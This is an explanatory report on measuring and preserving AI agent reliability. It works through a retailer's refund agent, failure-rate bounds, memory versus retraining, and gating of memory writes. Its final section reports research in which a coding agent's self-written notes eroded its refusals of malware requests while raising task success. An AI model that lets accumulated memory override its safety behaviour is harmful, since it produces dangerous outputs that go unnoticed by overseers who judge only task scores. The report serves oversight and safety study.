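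Interventions partway through a task are harder to score. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a car brakes and has no accident, but the safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Researchers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their simulation. If a clerk stops the agent before it has proposed a payment, the retailer may have to rerun the request in a test copy of its systems, ideally more than once.

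Finally, a company can check results repeatedly until they pass. Suppose the retailer will raise the cap after 300 clean requests and starts a new batch of 300 whenever one contains a failure. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing any one batch, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of the first ten. Over ten batches, the retailer would see around 30 failures in 3,000 requests, enough to show that the rate is far above 0.1%, but it can ignore them under this rule.

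*Agent Reliability Profiles* recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. The retailer should also set the number of tasks beforehand and count every failure. If it corrects the agent after a failure, starting a new count may be reasonable, but the tasks completed without failure before the correction were done by a different version of the agent, so it is uncertain how much they show about the new one.

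### How consistently agents repeat a success

A company might prefer to test the agent on prepared requests before it handles real ones. Running each test only once can be misleading, since an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two measures to separate average success from repeatable success. Pass^1 is the average share of attempts that succeed, and Pass^n is the share of tasks on which all n attempts succeed. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 90% on both. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at any task also has a Pass^1 of 90%, but its Pass^5 would be only about 59%.

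The first agent is easier to manage because the retailer can find the kinds of request it fails on and send them to staff. The second may fail on any request. If live requests are a fair sample, the 3/n bound applies to both agents, since each request is a new test. But a single pass through a fixed list of tests could make the second agent look reliable on requests it will sometimes get wrong.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, with the sampling temperature set to zero for models that allowed it. The tasks came from two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes, and GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files.

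The consistency score for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Scores were modest across all the models, and newer models did not reliably do better on both sets. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

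Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well a model predicts its own success, rose much less than accuracy over the two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Some areas improved more. Recent models broke the customer service rules less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. Many still did worse when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, which is particularly relevant to the retailer.

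The results are limited because Rabanser and colleagues used one software setup for each set of tasks and had a language model judge the rule violations. They also kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. With so few tasks, even a perfect score would be weak evidence about rare failures. If the 26 tasks were a random sample of real requests, passing all of them would support a failure rate below about 11%. Repeating each task five times shows how consistent the agent is, but doesn't provide 130 independent tasks.

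Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a pilot. They would demand more of an agent whose output takes effect without review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be useful to a clerk who checks its work, but it shouldn't issue refunds without review.

### How users widen autonomy in practice

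Users of coding agents seem to extend trust gradually, without calculating a failure rate. Anthropic found that full auto-approval becomes more common with experience. It also found that Claude Code's longest turns, in which the agent works without stopping, got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed as well as better models. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January.

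Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because the agent improved, but they may also have noticed fewer of its mistakes, so the number of interventions can't serve as a failure rate by itself.

Experience with an agent may also feel like stronger evidence than it is. If a user completed 750 sessions without a harmful error, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate below 0.4% per session. That may be good enough for code the user can test and revert, but it would be a weak basis for letting an agent delete customer records.

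On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and because experienced users may bring more of the complex work. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which provides some protection if it asks at the right moments. Still, a user who comes to trust the agent on short, supervised tasks and then leaves it alone with long ones is relying on a record from a different kind of work.

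## How a change to the agent weakens that record

After three weeks under its caps, the refund agent has handled 3,000 requests without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 0.1%. If the retailer lets the agent take notes or retrains its model, the agent customers deal with will be different, and the earlier version's 3,000 requests will be only indirect evidence of how often the new version fails.

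Learning therefore weakens the agent's existing record as evidence. The main argument for allowing memory updates before training is that a change affecting few requests weakens the record less than a change affecting all of them. How much less depends on what an old record can show about a new version.

### What the old record is worth

After a change, assessors often either reuse a record in full or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to reuse the record in part. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in a city through the winter and will now operate there through the summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. For each season, the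 assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

With 200 clean summer situations and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises the figure to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter situations replace about 120 summer ones, so the winter record keeps roughly an eighth of its value. A much longer winter record would add little, because the gain levels off at a limit that depends on the assessor's initial beliefs.

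The example doesn't directly cover an agent that learns, because the car stays the same while its surroundings change, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. The paper also states its theorem without proof. The figure of 120 is therefore an illustration, and the retailer can't use it as an exchange rate.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, do consider a change to the software itself. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails on a fraction p of tasks and has confidence c that its replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the replacement fails as often as the old system if the assessor is right, and on every task if the assessor is wrong. Its expected failure rate is then

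cp + (1 − c).

With p = 0.1% and c = 90%, this is about 10%, a hundred times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt about the replacement.

A few tests remove most of that doubt, since a system that failed on every task would fail the first one. In a similar example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate was at most 0.1% and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The worst-case expected rate is 11% before testing, about 0.5% after ten clean tests and 0.104% after 1,000. It never drops below 0.1%, however many clean tests follow, because "no worse" includes a system exactly as good as the old one.

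Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the assessor's beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one. This is too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 0.1% and the new one passes 100,000 tests. Starting from the old beliefs gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, while the conservative method gives 26 in a million. The results differ because the replacement for a very unreliable system might still be somewhat unreliable, and a moderate fault takes more tests to expose than a glaring one.

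To use any of these results, an assessor must state as a number how confident they are that the change does no harm, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had done so. Such confidence can also be wrong. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which tracks the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5. They believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it, but they lost the first Ariane 5 in 1996.

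The amount of further testing an update requires depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the original. Zhao and colleagues, whose self-driving car needed 69 million miles without a fatality under a strong prior belief, also consider what happens if the developer updates the car after it has driven that distance. If the assessor is certain the update is no worse, the car needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the original version needed, because the assessor's strong belief in near-perfect safety applied only to that version.

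Some changes preserve far more of the record. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, consider changes that should improve safety however safe the old version was, such as adding an independent monitor that can stop the car. Unless the monitor causes failures, the new version fails only when the old version would have failed too. If the assessor is 99% confident that the change is an improvement, a long enough failure-free record for the old version gives 99% confidence in the new one before it has driven at all.

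This result requires a stronger belief than "the new version is probably no worse". With only that belief, adding to a very long clean record can lower confidence in the new version. This happens because the worst-case calculation assigns the remaining doubt to cases where the old version was excellent and the new one isn't, and each additional clean trip makes those cases more likely.

For the retailer, lowering a cap or adding a check that holds suspicious refunds would be the safer kind of change. Memory updates and retraining are riskier because either can cause mistakes that the old agent would never have made. To keep most of the record after either one, the retailer has to show that most requests are unaffected.

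### A note that affects one request in ten

Suppose the agent stores the note "This carrier scans parcels early", and the retrieval step adds it to 10% of requests. On the other 90%, the model has the same input and weights as before, so its chance of failing stays the same and the old record still applies.

Let p be the old failure rate across all requests, r the share of requests that the note affects, and q the unknown failure rate on that share. Failures on the unaffected requests can't exceed p as a share of the total, so the new failure rate is at most

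p + rq.

Before any test, q could be as high as 100%, so the bound is 0.1% + 10%, or 10.1%. If the agent handles 300 affected requests without a failure, the 3/n rule puts q below 1%, and the bound falls to 0.1% + 10% × 1%, or 0.2%. Each part of that sum has 95% confidence, so the retailer can claim the 0.2% bound with at least 90% confidence.

This way of combining evidence resembles an established method in software engineering. When engineers can't test a whole system at once, they test its components separately and derive a cautious bound on the whole system's reliability, as *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes.

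New weights affect every request, so no part of the old record carries over unchanged. To claim a failure rate below 0.2% with 90% confidence, the retailer must start again and record about 1,150 requests without a failure, which is the n that solves (1 − 0.002)^n = 0.1.

| Share of requests affected | Upper bound before any test | Clean affected requests needed for a 0.2% bound | Live requests needed to collect them |
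|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a narrow note) | 1.1% | About 30 | About 3,000 |
| 10% (the carrier note) | 10.1% | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 25% (a broad note) | 25.1% | About 750 | About 3,000 |
| 100% (new weights) | 100% | About 1,150 | About 1,150 |

Memory does worse than new weights in the last column because the carrier note affects only one live request in ten. The retailer therefore needs about 3,000 requests, or three weeks, to collect 300 affected ones. With new weights, it would reach the same bound in about eight days. If a note affected more than about 38% of requests, the retailer would do better to ignore the old record and test the new version from scratch.

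The narrower change does require less testing before release. The retailer can select 300 past requests to which the note applies and run them in a test copy of its systems. If a clerk takes five minutes to check each result, the checking takes 25 hours, compared with about 96 hours for 1,150 requests. The selected requests must include a fair share of disputes and other hard cases.

The narrower change also exposes fewer customers to a mistake. On an average day, a bad note can spoil about 14 of the 143 requests, while bad weights can spoil all of them. If staff take three days to find the fault, a bad note can affect about 43 customers and bad weights about 429. The difference in wrong payments is much smaller, at most $4,290 against $6,000, because the daily cap limits the damage from bad weights. The narrower change is therefore most useful for limiting harms that a spending cap doesn't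 cover, such as wrongly refusing refunds.

These advantages shrink as notes accumulate. If the agent stores ten notes that each affect a different tenth of requests, together they affect all of its work. Testing each note on 300 cases would give a total bound of 0.1% + 10 × 0.1%, or 1.1%, but the guaranteed joint confidence would be only 45%, because each of the eleven bounds could be wrong. Testing the ten notes together as one new version would take 1,150 clean requests, the same as for new weights. If an agent writes several notes a day, its earlier record could stop applying within weeks.

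### Whether other requests stay the same

The calculation assumes that the note doesn't affect the other 90% of requests. This holds if the note never enters the model's input on those requests and has no indirect effect on them. Some harnesses load the whole memory into every task, so one note affects every task. Others retrieve items by similarity and may include the carrier note when handling a complaint about a broken vase because both mention a parcel.

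*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a pilot study that suggests an irrelevant note may not be harmless, even though the model could ignore it. The study tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten workplace security tasks, such as deciding when to disclose a data breach. In one condition, a model received a short description of how to behave, followed by the task. In another, it also received 50 stored questions and answers about software tools, all unrelated to the tasks.

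The added items made the answers much shorter. GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 1,580 characters to 575, and Claude Haiku's from 1,726 to 1,143. The stored answers were brief, and the models may have copied their style. Tallam also found a shift in meaning, but this is harder to interpret because the study didn't measure how much two answers to the same input would differ by chance.

Tallam ran the pilot to study what remains after someone reverses a change to an agent, and cautions that it can't separate a lasting effect of the change from a general sensitivity to extra text. Either explanation is a problem for the reach calculation, because material unrelated to the task altered the response. But the pilot doesn't show that the answers got worse, because nobody scored them for errors. It also added 50 items, which is much more than one note.

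*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory in language models, calls the harmful version of this effect cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one area influences an answer in another where it is irrelevant. At the retailer, the note about early scans might make the agent suspicious of a customer whose parcel arrived on time but damaged.

The retailer should therefore count a request as affected whenever the note enters the model's input, whatever the note is about. The retrieval log shows how many requests this includes. If the carrier handles 10% of parcels but the note appears in 30% of requests, the bound before testing is 30.1%, and the retailer needs about 900 clean affected cases rather than 300.

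A retrieval log won't show every indirect effect. While handling an affected request, the agent may write a second note and later retrieve it for an unrelated request. If the carrier note causes a run of wrong refunds, they could use up the day's $2,000 by noon, and every customer who writes in the afternoon will have to wait for a clerk. A store shared by several people can also mix up their information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that traced leaks between users to a shared store where retrieval returned another person's entries.

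Even so, the retailer can investigate how far a note's effects reach by listing the requests in which the note never appeared and checking whether their results changed. It can't do this after retraining, because every request then uses the new weights.

### How visible and reversible each change is

Reach is not the only difference between memory and training. A company also needs to see what has changed and be able to undo it. Tallam's framework combines these concerns in a score for five layers of an agent: its original training, its later training in acceptable behaviour, its self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. The self-description is a file that tells the agent what it is and how to behave, and the harness loads it into every task. Each layer has a "governance load", meant to show how hard it is to control:

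governance load = (rate of change × effect on later behaviour × (1 − reversibility)) / (observability + 0.05).

All four inputs run from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 stops the score from growing without limit when a layer is almost impossible to observe. A layer scores high if it changes often, strongly affects what the agent does, and is hard to reverse or observe.

| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on later behaviour | Reversibility | Observability | Governance load |
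|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The two kinds of training before release score below 0.1, mainly because they rarely change once the agent is in use.

Tallam chose the inputs to illustrate the formula and did not measure them. The ranking of memory and weights depends heavily on these choices. If the weights changed half as often, their score would fall to 0.45, below that of memory. The reversibility of 0.10 for weights also looks low for a company that can reload a saved copy of the old model. Raising that input to 0.90 would cut the weights' original score to 0.10. Memory's score would also fall, to about 0.09, if its reversibility were 0.90 because the company recorded where each note came from and could delete a note along with everything the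 agent had derived from it. The formula is a useful list of things to consider, but its scores don't establish that memory is safer than training.

The low score for self-description fits poorly with the usual sequence, which treats an edit to standing instructions as a policy change and places it after memory. By Tallam's criteria, such an edit is the easiest change to control, because staff can read and reverse it. Ranking changes by reach would instead put memory first, because a note enters only some requests while an instruction enters every one.

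| Change | Reach | Visibility | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory note | Requests that retrieve it, and any that use later notes derived from it | Staff can read the text but can't easily predict its effect | Delete the note and everything derived from it |
| Standing instruction | Every request | Staff can read the text and compare versions, but must test the effect | Restore the old file, and check notes written in the meantime |
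| Weights | Every request | Staff can't read the change and must rely on tests | Reload the saved model, and check notes written in the meantime |

Memory is clearly easier to inspect than weights, but reading a note doesn't always reveal how it will affect the agent. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) warns that memory can look harmless and still influence what an agent produces later. For example, a reviewer might approve the note "Customers of this carrier are usually right" as a plain observation, without expecting the agent to stop checking those customers' claims.

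Undoing a change can also be less complete than it looks. Tallam tested this with an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description called for careful answers that were open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers, then put the agent through conversations in which users asked for speed and few caveats. The agent chose what to store from these conversations. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memory.

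A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five tasks, one of which was advising on a suspicious payment. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, the original agent averaged 2.0 and the edited one 7.0. After the restoration, the average was 5.4. The share of the shift that survived was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Five tasks and one judge are too few to treat 68% as a general figure. The experiment also didn't test an agent that kept its original self-description while users asked it for speed. One of the prompts told the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. A stored request like that might make any agent more decisive, even one with an unedited self-description. The 68% could therefore reflect the effect of the notes more than any lasting effect of the edit. In both cases, restoring the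 visible instructions did not by itself restore the behaviour.

Suppose the retailer's staff tell the agent in December to settle late-parcel claims quickly, then restore the old instructions in January. Notes the agent saved in December, such as "Customers prefer a refund to an investigation", would still be in its memory. It would have the same instructions as in November, when it earned its clean record, but because of those notes it might pay claims that it would have checked then.

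To return to the version it tested, the retailer has to restore the instructions, the memory and the model to the same date. The November record would then apply again if customers were still sending the same kinds of request. The retailer would also lose any useful notes the agent had written since that date.

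## How an agent learns from memory, and how the writes are limited

In the memory stage, a stored note changes a decision only if it enters the model's input. The retailer can therefore control the learning both when the agent stores a note and when the harness adds that note to a later request.

### One lesson through the cycle

Suppose a customer writes on Monday that a parcel marked as delivered hasn't arrived. The refund agent pays her $60, and the parcel turns up on Tuesday, because the carrier had scanned it a day early. An agent that learned from this would ask the next customer to check again a day later before paying a refund.

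*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes a memory system that extracts such lessons automatically. When a task ends, a language model reads the log and judges whether the agent succeeded. It then writes up to three lessons, which can be strategies that worked or mistakes to avoid. The system stores them under an embedding of the original request, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new request arrives, the system finds the past request with the most similar embedding and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions. It also asks the agent to say, before acting, whether it will use each lesson.

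Judging the outcome is the hardest step for the retailer. On Monday evening, the log shows a prompt refund and a grateful customer, so a model that reads only the log would probably count the task as a success. It might store the lesson "Refund missing parcels quickly". Staff can see the mistake on Tuesday, when they can compare the refund with the delivery record. If the harness waits for that comparison, the agent can store a better note: "This carrier scans parcels early, and they may arrive the next day."

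Before the note is stored, a filter should remove the customer's name and address and check whether the memory already holds something similar. ReasoningBank instead adds every new lesson and removes none, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted to keep their experiment simple.

On Thursday, another customer reports a missing parcel from the same carrier. The harness retrieves the note, and the agent asks him to check again on Friday. The model is the same as on Monday, but the agent's policy also depends on what the harness retrieves:

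π(a | s, m),

where a is the action, s the situation and m the retrieved items. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, use nearly the same expression for an agent that learns from stored lessons. On Monday, m was empty. On Thursday, it contained the carrier note, which made paying at once less likely.

The harness may not retrieve the right item every time. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, include this in their formula for an agent that draws on a bank of past cases, M:

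π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c).

Here μ is the probability of retrieving case c, p is the probability that the model takes action a after reading it, and the sum runs over all cases in the bank. Suppose the harness retrieves the carrier note on 80% of relevant requests and an unrelated note on the other 20%. Suppose also that the agent pays at once 10% of the time after reading the carrier note and 60% of the time after reading the unrelated one. It then pays at once on 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of these requests. If the harness always retrieved the carrier note, the rate would fall to 10% without any change to the note or the model.

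In one version of Memento, a small neural network learns from past results which cases to retrieve. The language model stays fixed, but the network's weights change, which influences the cases the agent receives on every later task. A company that wants to allow only new notes should keep this network fixed too, or treat each update to it as a policy change.

### Kinds of memory

"Memory" can refer to material with very different origins. The table shows four kinds that the retailer might keep.

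| Kind | Example | Usual writer | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated knowledge base | "Customers may return sale items within 14 days" | Staff | Staff replace an entry when the facts change |
| Record of a past case | The log of Monday's refund, with its outcome | The harness | It stays as written until someone deletes it |
| Stored procedure | The steps for tracing a parcel with the carrier | Staff or the agent | The writer revises it when a tool or form changes |
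| Lesson | "This carrier scans parcels early" | The agent | The agent merges it with later lessons or replaces it |

An agent that has only a curated knowledge base does not learn from its own work, however often staff update the entries. It can learn from the records and lessons that its work produces. A record preserves the details of a case but can run to many pages. A lesson is short but may leave out the conditions under which it was true, such as that the carrier scans early only in December.

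*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report from IBM, recommends keeping different kinds of memory in separate but linked stores. One reason is that long records can crowd short facts out of search results. In the report's example, a user tells a coding agent to "always target Java 11". After a week of long task logs, retrieval no longer finds that instruction, although it is still in memory.

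### Who may write, and who reads the result

The retailer can gradually loosen the limits on what the agent writes to memory, as it does with payments. At the strictest setting, the agent can search the memory but not add to it. Staff write every entry, so a quota is of little use. Source records let a clerk trace a wrong answer to the policy document behind it, and an expiry date removes a Christmas returns offer in January. A version history shows what the agent could have read on the day of a disputed refund. Deleting an entry is simple because the agent has written no notes based on it.

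The retailer could then let the agent draft notes for a clerk to approve. At three lessons per request, 1,000 requests a week could produce 3,000 drafts, and a clerk who spent a minute on each would need 50 hours. A quota of 100 drafts a week cuts that to under two hours. The source record lets the clerk check a draft against Monday's refund and the delivery record rather than guess whether it is true. Drafts that nobody reviews should expire unused. The version history records what the clerk changed. Rejected drafts should leave both the review queue and the search index.

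Some notes may not need approval if they can affect only one customer or one task. If the agent wrongly records that a customer prefers email, and the note expires after 30 days, the mistake might spoil one or two requests. An unreviewed note that the harness retrieved on 10% of all requests would affect about 430 requests in those 30 days. Jayaram and colleagues point out that such restrictions must cover retrieval, merging and deletion as well as storage. For example, a private note can still spread if a nightly job merges similar notes from different customers.

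Quotas at this level stop one customer from filling the memory with repeated messages. A source record shows staff which conversation produced a note, and a version history lets them restore that customer's notes to last week's state without changing anyone else's. If the customer asks the retailer to erase her data, staff have to delete the note, the case log and any lessons drawn from the log.

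Sharing notes across agents can save the most repeated work, but it also spreads mistakes furthest. If the retailer runs ten national websites, all ten agents could learn about the early scans from one parcel. Staff in other countries could see from the source record that the evidence was a single delivery elsewhere. Each copy should carry the original's expiry date and version number, and a deletion has to reach every copy. A publishing quota would limit how much one faulty agent could spread. Jayaram and colleagues recommend keeping notes private by default and having agents share them only through a deliberate step.

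Approval helps only if the check behind it can reject an item. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), cites a study of EvoMap, a network in which agents share what they have learned. Of more than 1.5 million shared items, 98% were never reused, and over 84% of the approved items passed the quality checks with tests that checked nothing.

### A rule for accepting updates

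Zhou, Hu and colleagues express the decision to accept a lasting change as a rule. Let z be the agent's stored state and u a proposed update. The next state, z′, is

z′ = Apply(z, u) if Gate(u; v, p, ρ) = 1, and z′ = z otherwise.

The gate takes three inputs. The validation evidence, v, shows how the update performed in tests. The provenance, p, records where the update came from and who has the authority to make it. The scope, ρ, defines where the agent may reuse it. For the carrier note, v might be the results on 300 past requests. The provenance might be a link to Monday's refund and the name of the clerk who approved it, and the scope might be that carrier's parcels on one website. If the gate rejects the note, the memory doesn't change.

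The rule doesn't specify how strict the gate should be, but the survey recommends matching its strictness to the damage a bad update could do. A narrow fact might pass easily, provided the agent checks it again on retrieval, while a change to the harness might need tests on unfamiliar tasks and a way to undo it. An agent that adopts a lesson in the middle of a task can use it immediately but hasn't yet seen how the task ends, as with Monday's refund. If it waits until the task ends, it has better evidence but may repeat the mistake in the meantime.

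A note that passes may still conflict with one already in memory. Suppose the carrier fixes its scanners in March, and the agent drafts the note "This carrier's scans are now accurate". If the harness adds it and keeps the old note, the agent may retrieve either one and treat similar customers differently. Jayaram and colleagues want the memory software to decide whether to add a new item, merge it with an old one, replace the old one with it, hold it for review or reject it. Here, the new note should replace the old one once staff have checked the recent scans.

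Coding tools already gate memory writes in different ways. According to the survey, which describes products as of September 2026, Google's Gemini CLI drafts memories and skills automatically but applies them only if the user approves. Claude Code writes notes first, and users can then read and edit them. GitHub Copilot attaches source citations to the facts it stores about a codebase, checks each fact against the current code before using it, and retires unused facts.

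Writing a note before asking the user saves them time, but a bad note can affect several tasks before anyone reads it. Asking first avoids that if users read what they approve, but they may not. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, often approve the agent's actions automatically. Copilot's check needs less attention from users but works only when there is a source to check against. The retailer could check the note about early scans against the carrier's tracking data every week. It has no comparable record for a note such as "This customer seems honest", which is a good reason not to store it. The survey describes how these products work but doesn't compare how often each one keeps a bad note.

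### What memory adds to performance

Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, an early version of this kind of learning, in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent writes down what went wrong and reads that note before trying again. Zhou, Hu and colleagues list a score of 91.0% for Reflexion on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but this final score doesn't show how much the notes contributed. Newer systems also apply lessons to different tasks, which is closer to what the retailer needs.

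Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank with an agent that started with an empty memory, received its tasks one at a time and had no access to the correct answers. The web tasks involved sites such as an online shop and a forum, and the coding tasks involved fixing real software bugs.

| Tasks | Model | Success without memory | Success with memory | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 684 web tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 → 8.3 |
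| 684 web tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 → 7.4 |
| 684 web tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 → 7.3 |
| 500 coding tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| 500 coding tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 21.1 → 19.8 |

Memory helped in all five comparisons. Treating the runs with and without memory as independent samples gives each difference a standard error of about three percentage points. The gains of 7.2 and 8.3 points are then unlikely to be due to chance, but the three smaller gains are less convincing on their own. Even with memory, the agents failed on about half of the web tasks.

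The form of the memory also mattered. An older method that stores only routines from successful tasks slightly lowered Claude's success rate on the web tasks, from 41.7% to 40.8%. ReasoningBank also stores lessons from failures, which seemed to help. On 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, a difference of only six tasks.

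ReasoningBank's judge labelled only 72.7% of attempts correctly on the shopping tasks. At that accuracy, it would mislabel about 273 of the retailer's 1,000 weekly requests. Ouyang and colleagues found similar success rates when they simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%, so the agent could evidently learn from imperfect labels. But they measured completed tasks, and an agent can complete more tasks while also making more harmful mistakes.

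The results for Memento are harder to interpret. Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested it on about 3,200 research questions from seven collections. GPT-4.1 planned the work, o4-mini carried it out and a third model graded the answers. Stored cases raised the score from 72.2 to 80.4 out of 100. In another test, the agent collected cases from four of the collections and then answered questions from the other three. Its scores on those three rose by 4.7 to 9.6 points, which suggests that stored cases can help with unfamiliar kinds of questions.

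In a further experiment with five rounds, stored cases helped much less. The agent's score rose from 79.8 to 84.9 with cases, and from 80.5 to 85.4 when it also learned which cases to retrieve. Without any cases, it rose from 78.7 to 84.5. The cases therefore added at most one point by the last round, and something else must explain most of the improvement, perhaps repeated attempts at the same questions.

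Zhou, Chen and colleagues also report that Memento did better than the best system that learned through training, which scored 60.5. This comparison is weak evidence on whether memory is better than training, because the trained system used a small model with 7 billion parameters and Memento scored 72.2 even without its cases.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance tasks over strong baselines. Its method improves both memory and standing instructions, and a new standing instruction counts as a policy change in the staged sequence, so these averages don't isolate the effect of notes. The models in the ReasoningBank and Memento experiments date from 2025. Newer models may use notes better, or may already contain much of the same information.

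### Missed notes, crowded input and missing skills

A correct note doesn't help if the harness fails to retrieve it. ReasoningBank matches a new request with past requests, not with the lessons, and by default it uses only the closest match. If a customer writes that her son's birthday present never came, the closest match may be another complaint about a present, sent with a different carrier. The agent would then miss the note about early scans. The retailer could label each note with the carrier's name and search by that label. To measure the problem, it could take 100 past requests to which the note applies and count how often the harness retrieves the note.

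Retrieving more notes makes the agent less likely to miss a relevant one, but it also fills the model's input with irrelevant text. In one test, Memento scored 72.2 with no cases, 77.9 with one, 78.5 with four and 78.1 with 32. Most of the improvement came from the first case, and using 32 cases required much more processing than using four, for a slightly lower score.

Agents can also lose information when they rewrite their notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) argues that learning in text has advantages over training: people can read the text, companies can deploy it quickly and move it between systems, and it is immune to catastrophic forgetting. The last claim is true of the model, whose weights don't change, but the text can still deteriorate. *Agentic Context Engineering* describes "context collapse", in which repeated rewriting gradually removes detail.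 After several rounds of summarising, "This carrier scans parcels early in December" might become "Carrier scans are unreliable", and the agent might start to doubt every delivery record. The paper's remedy is to make small, structured changes to the notes and leave the rest as it is.

Finally, some skills are hard to put into words. A note listing the usual signs of damage in transit won't help a model that can't see the crack in a customer's photo of a vase. Memento had a similar difficulty with Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level academic questions. Stored cases raised its score from 17.4 to 24.4, but Zhou, Chen and colleagues observe that tools and planning can't reliably make up for specialist knowledge the model lacks. Research cited in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* also finds that weaker models often fail to use the lessons they have stored. In these cases, more notes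 are unlikely to help much, and the retailer would need a better model or further training.

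## How learning from memory goes wrong

An agent that learns only from memory can become less safe even though it still runs on the model the company tested. Training taught that model to refuse harmful requests, but the agent's choices also depend on what the harness retrieves. A new note can therefore lead the same model, with the same weights, to do something it would otherwise have refused.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether this happens. They divide an agent into four parts that can change: the model, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, meaning the order in which the agent calls the model and combines its answers. After each task, an update rule f uses the log τ and the feedback r to turn the current agent θ into the next one:

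θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Designers usually choose the rule f to raise the agent's score on its tasks. If the score doesn't measure some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, the rule does nothing to preserve it. Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when this process leads to unintended harm.

### A coding agent that refused less often

SE-Agent is a coding agent that summarises its past work into strategies for later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B on 50 real software bugs for three rounds. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious software, with and without the strategies from the bug fixing.

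The model refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%) without the notes and 87 (54.4%) with them. Successful attacks rose from one (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). For the other 40 requests made with the notes, the agent didn't refuse, but its answer didn't count as a successful attack.

The notes also raised the share of bugs the agent fixed from 46% to 60%, so a company that judged memory updates by task success alone would have accepted them.

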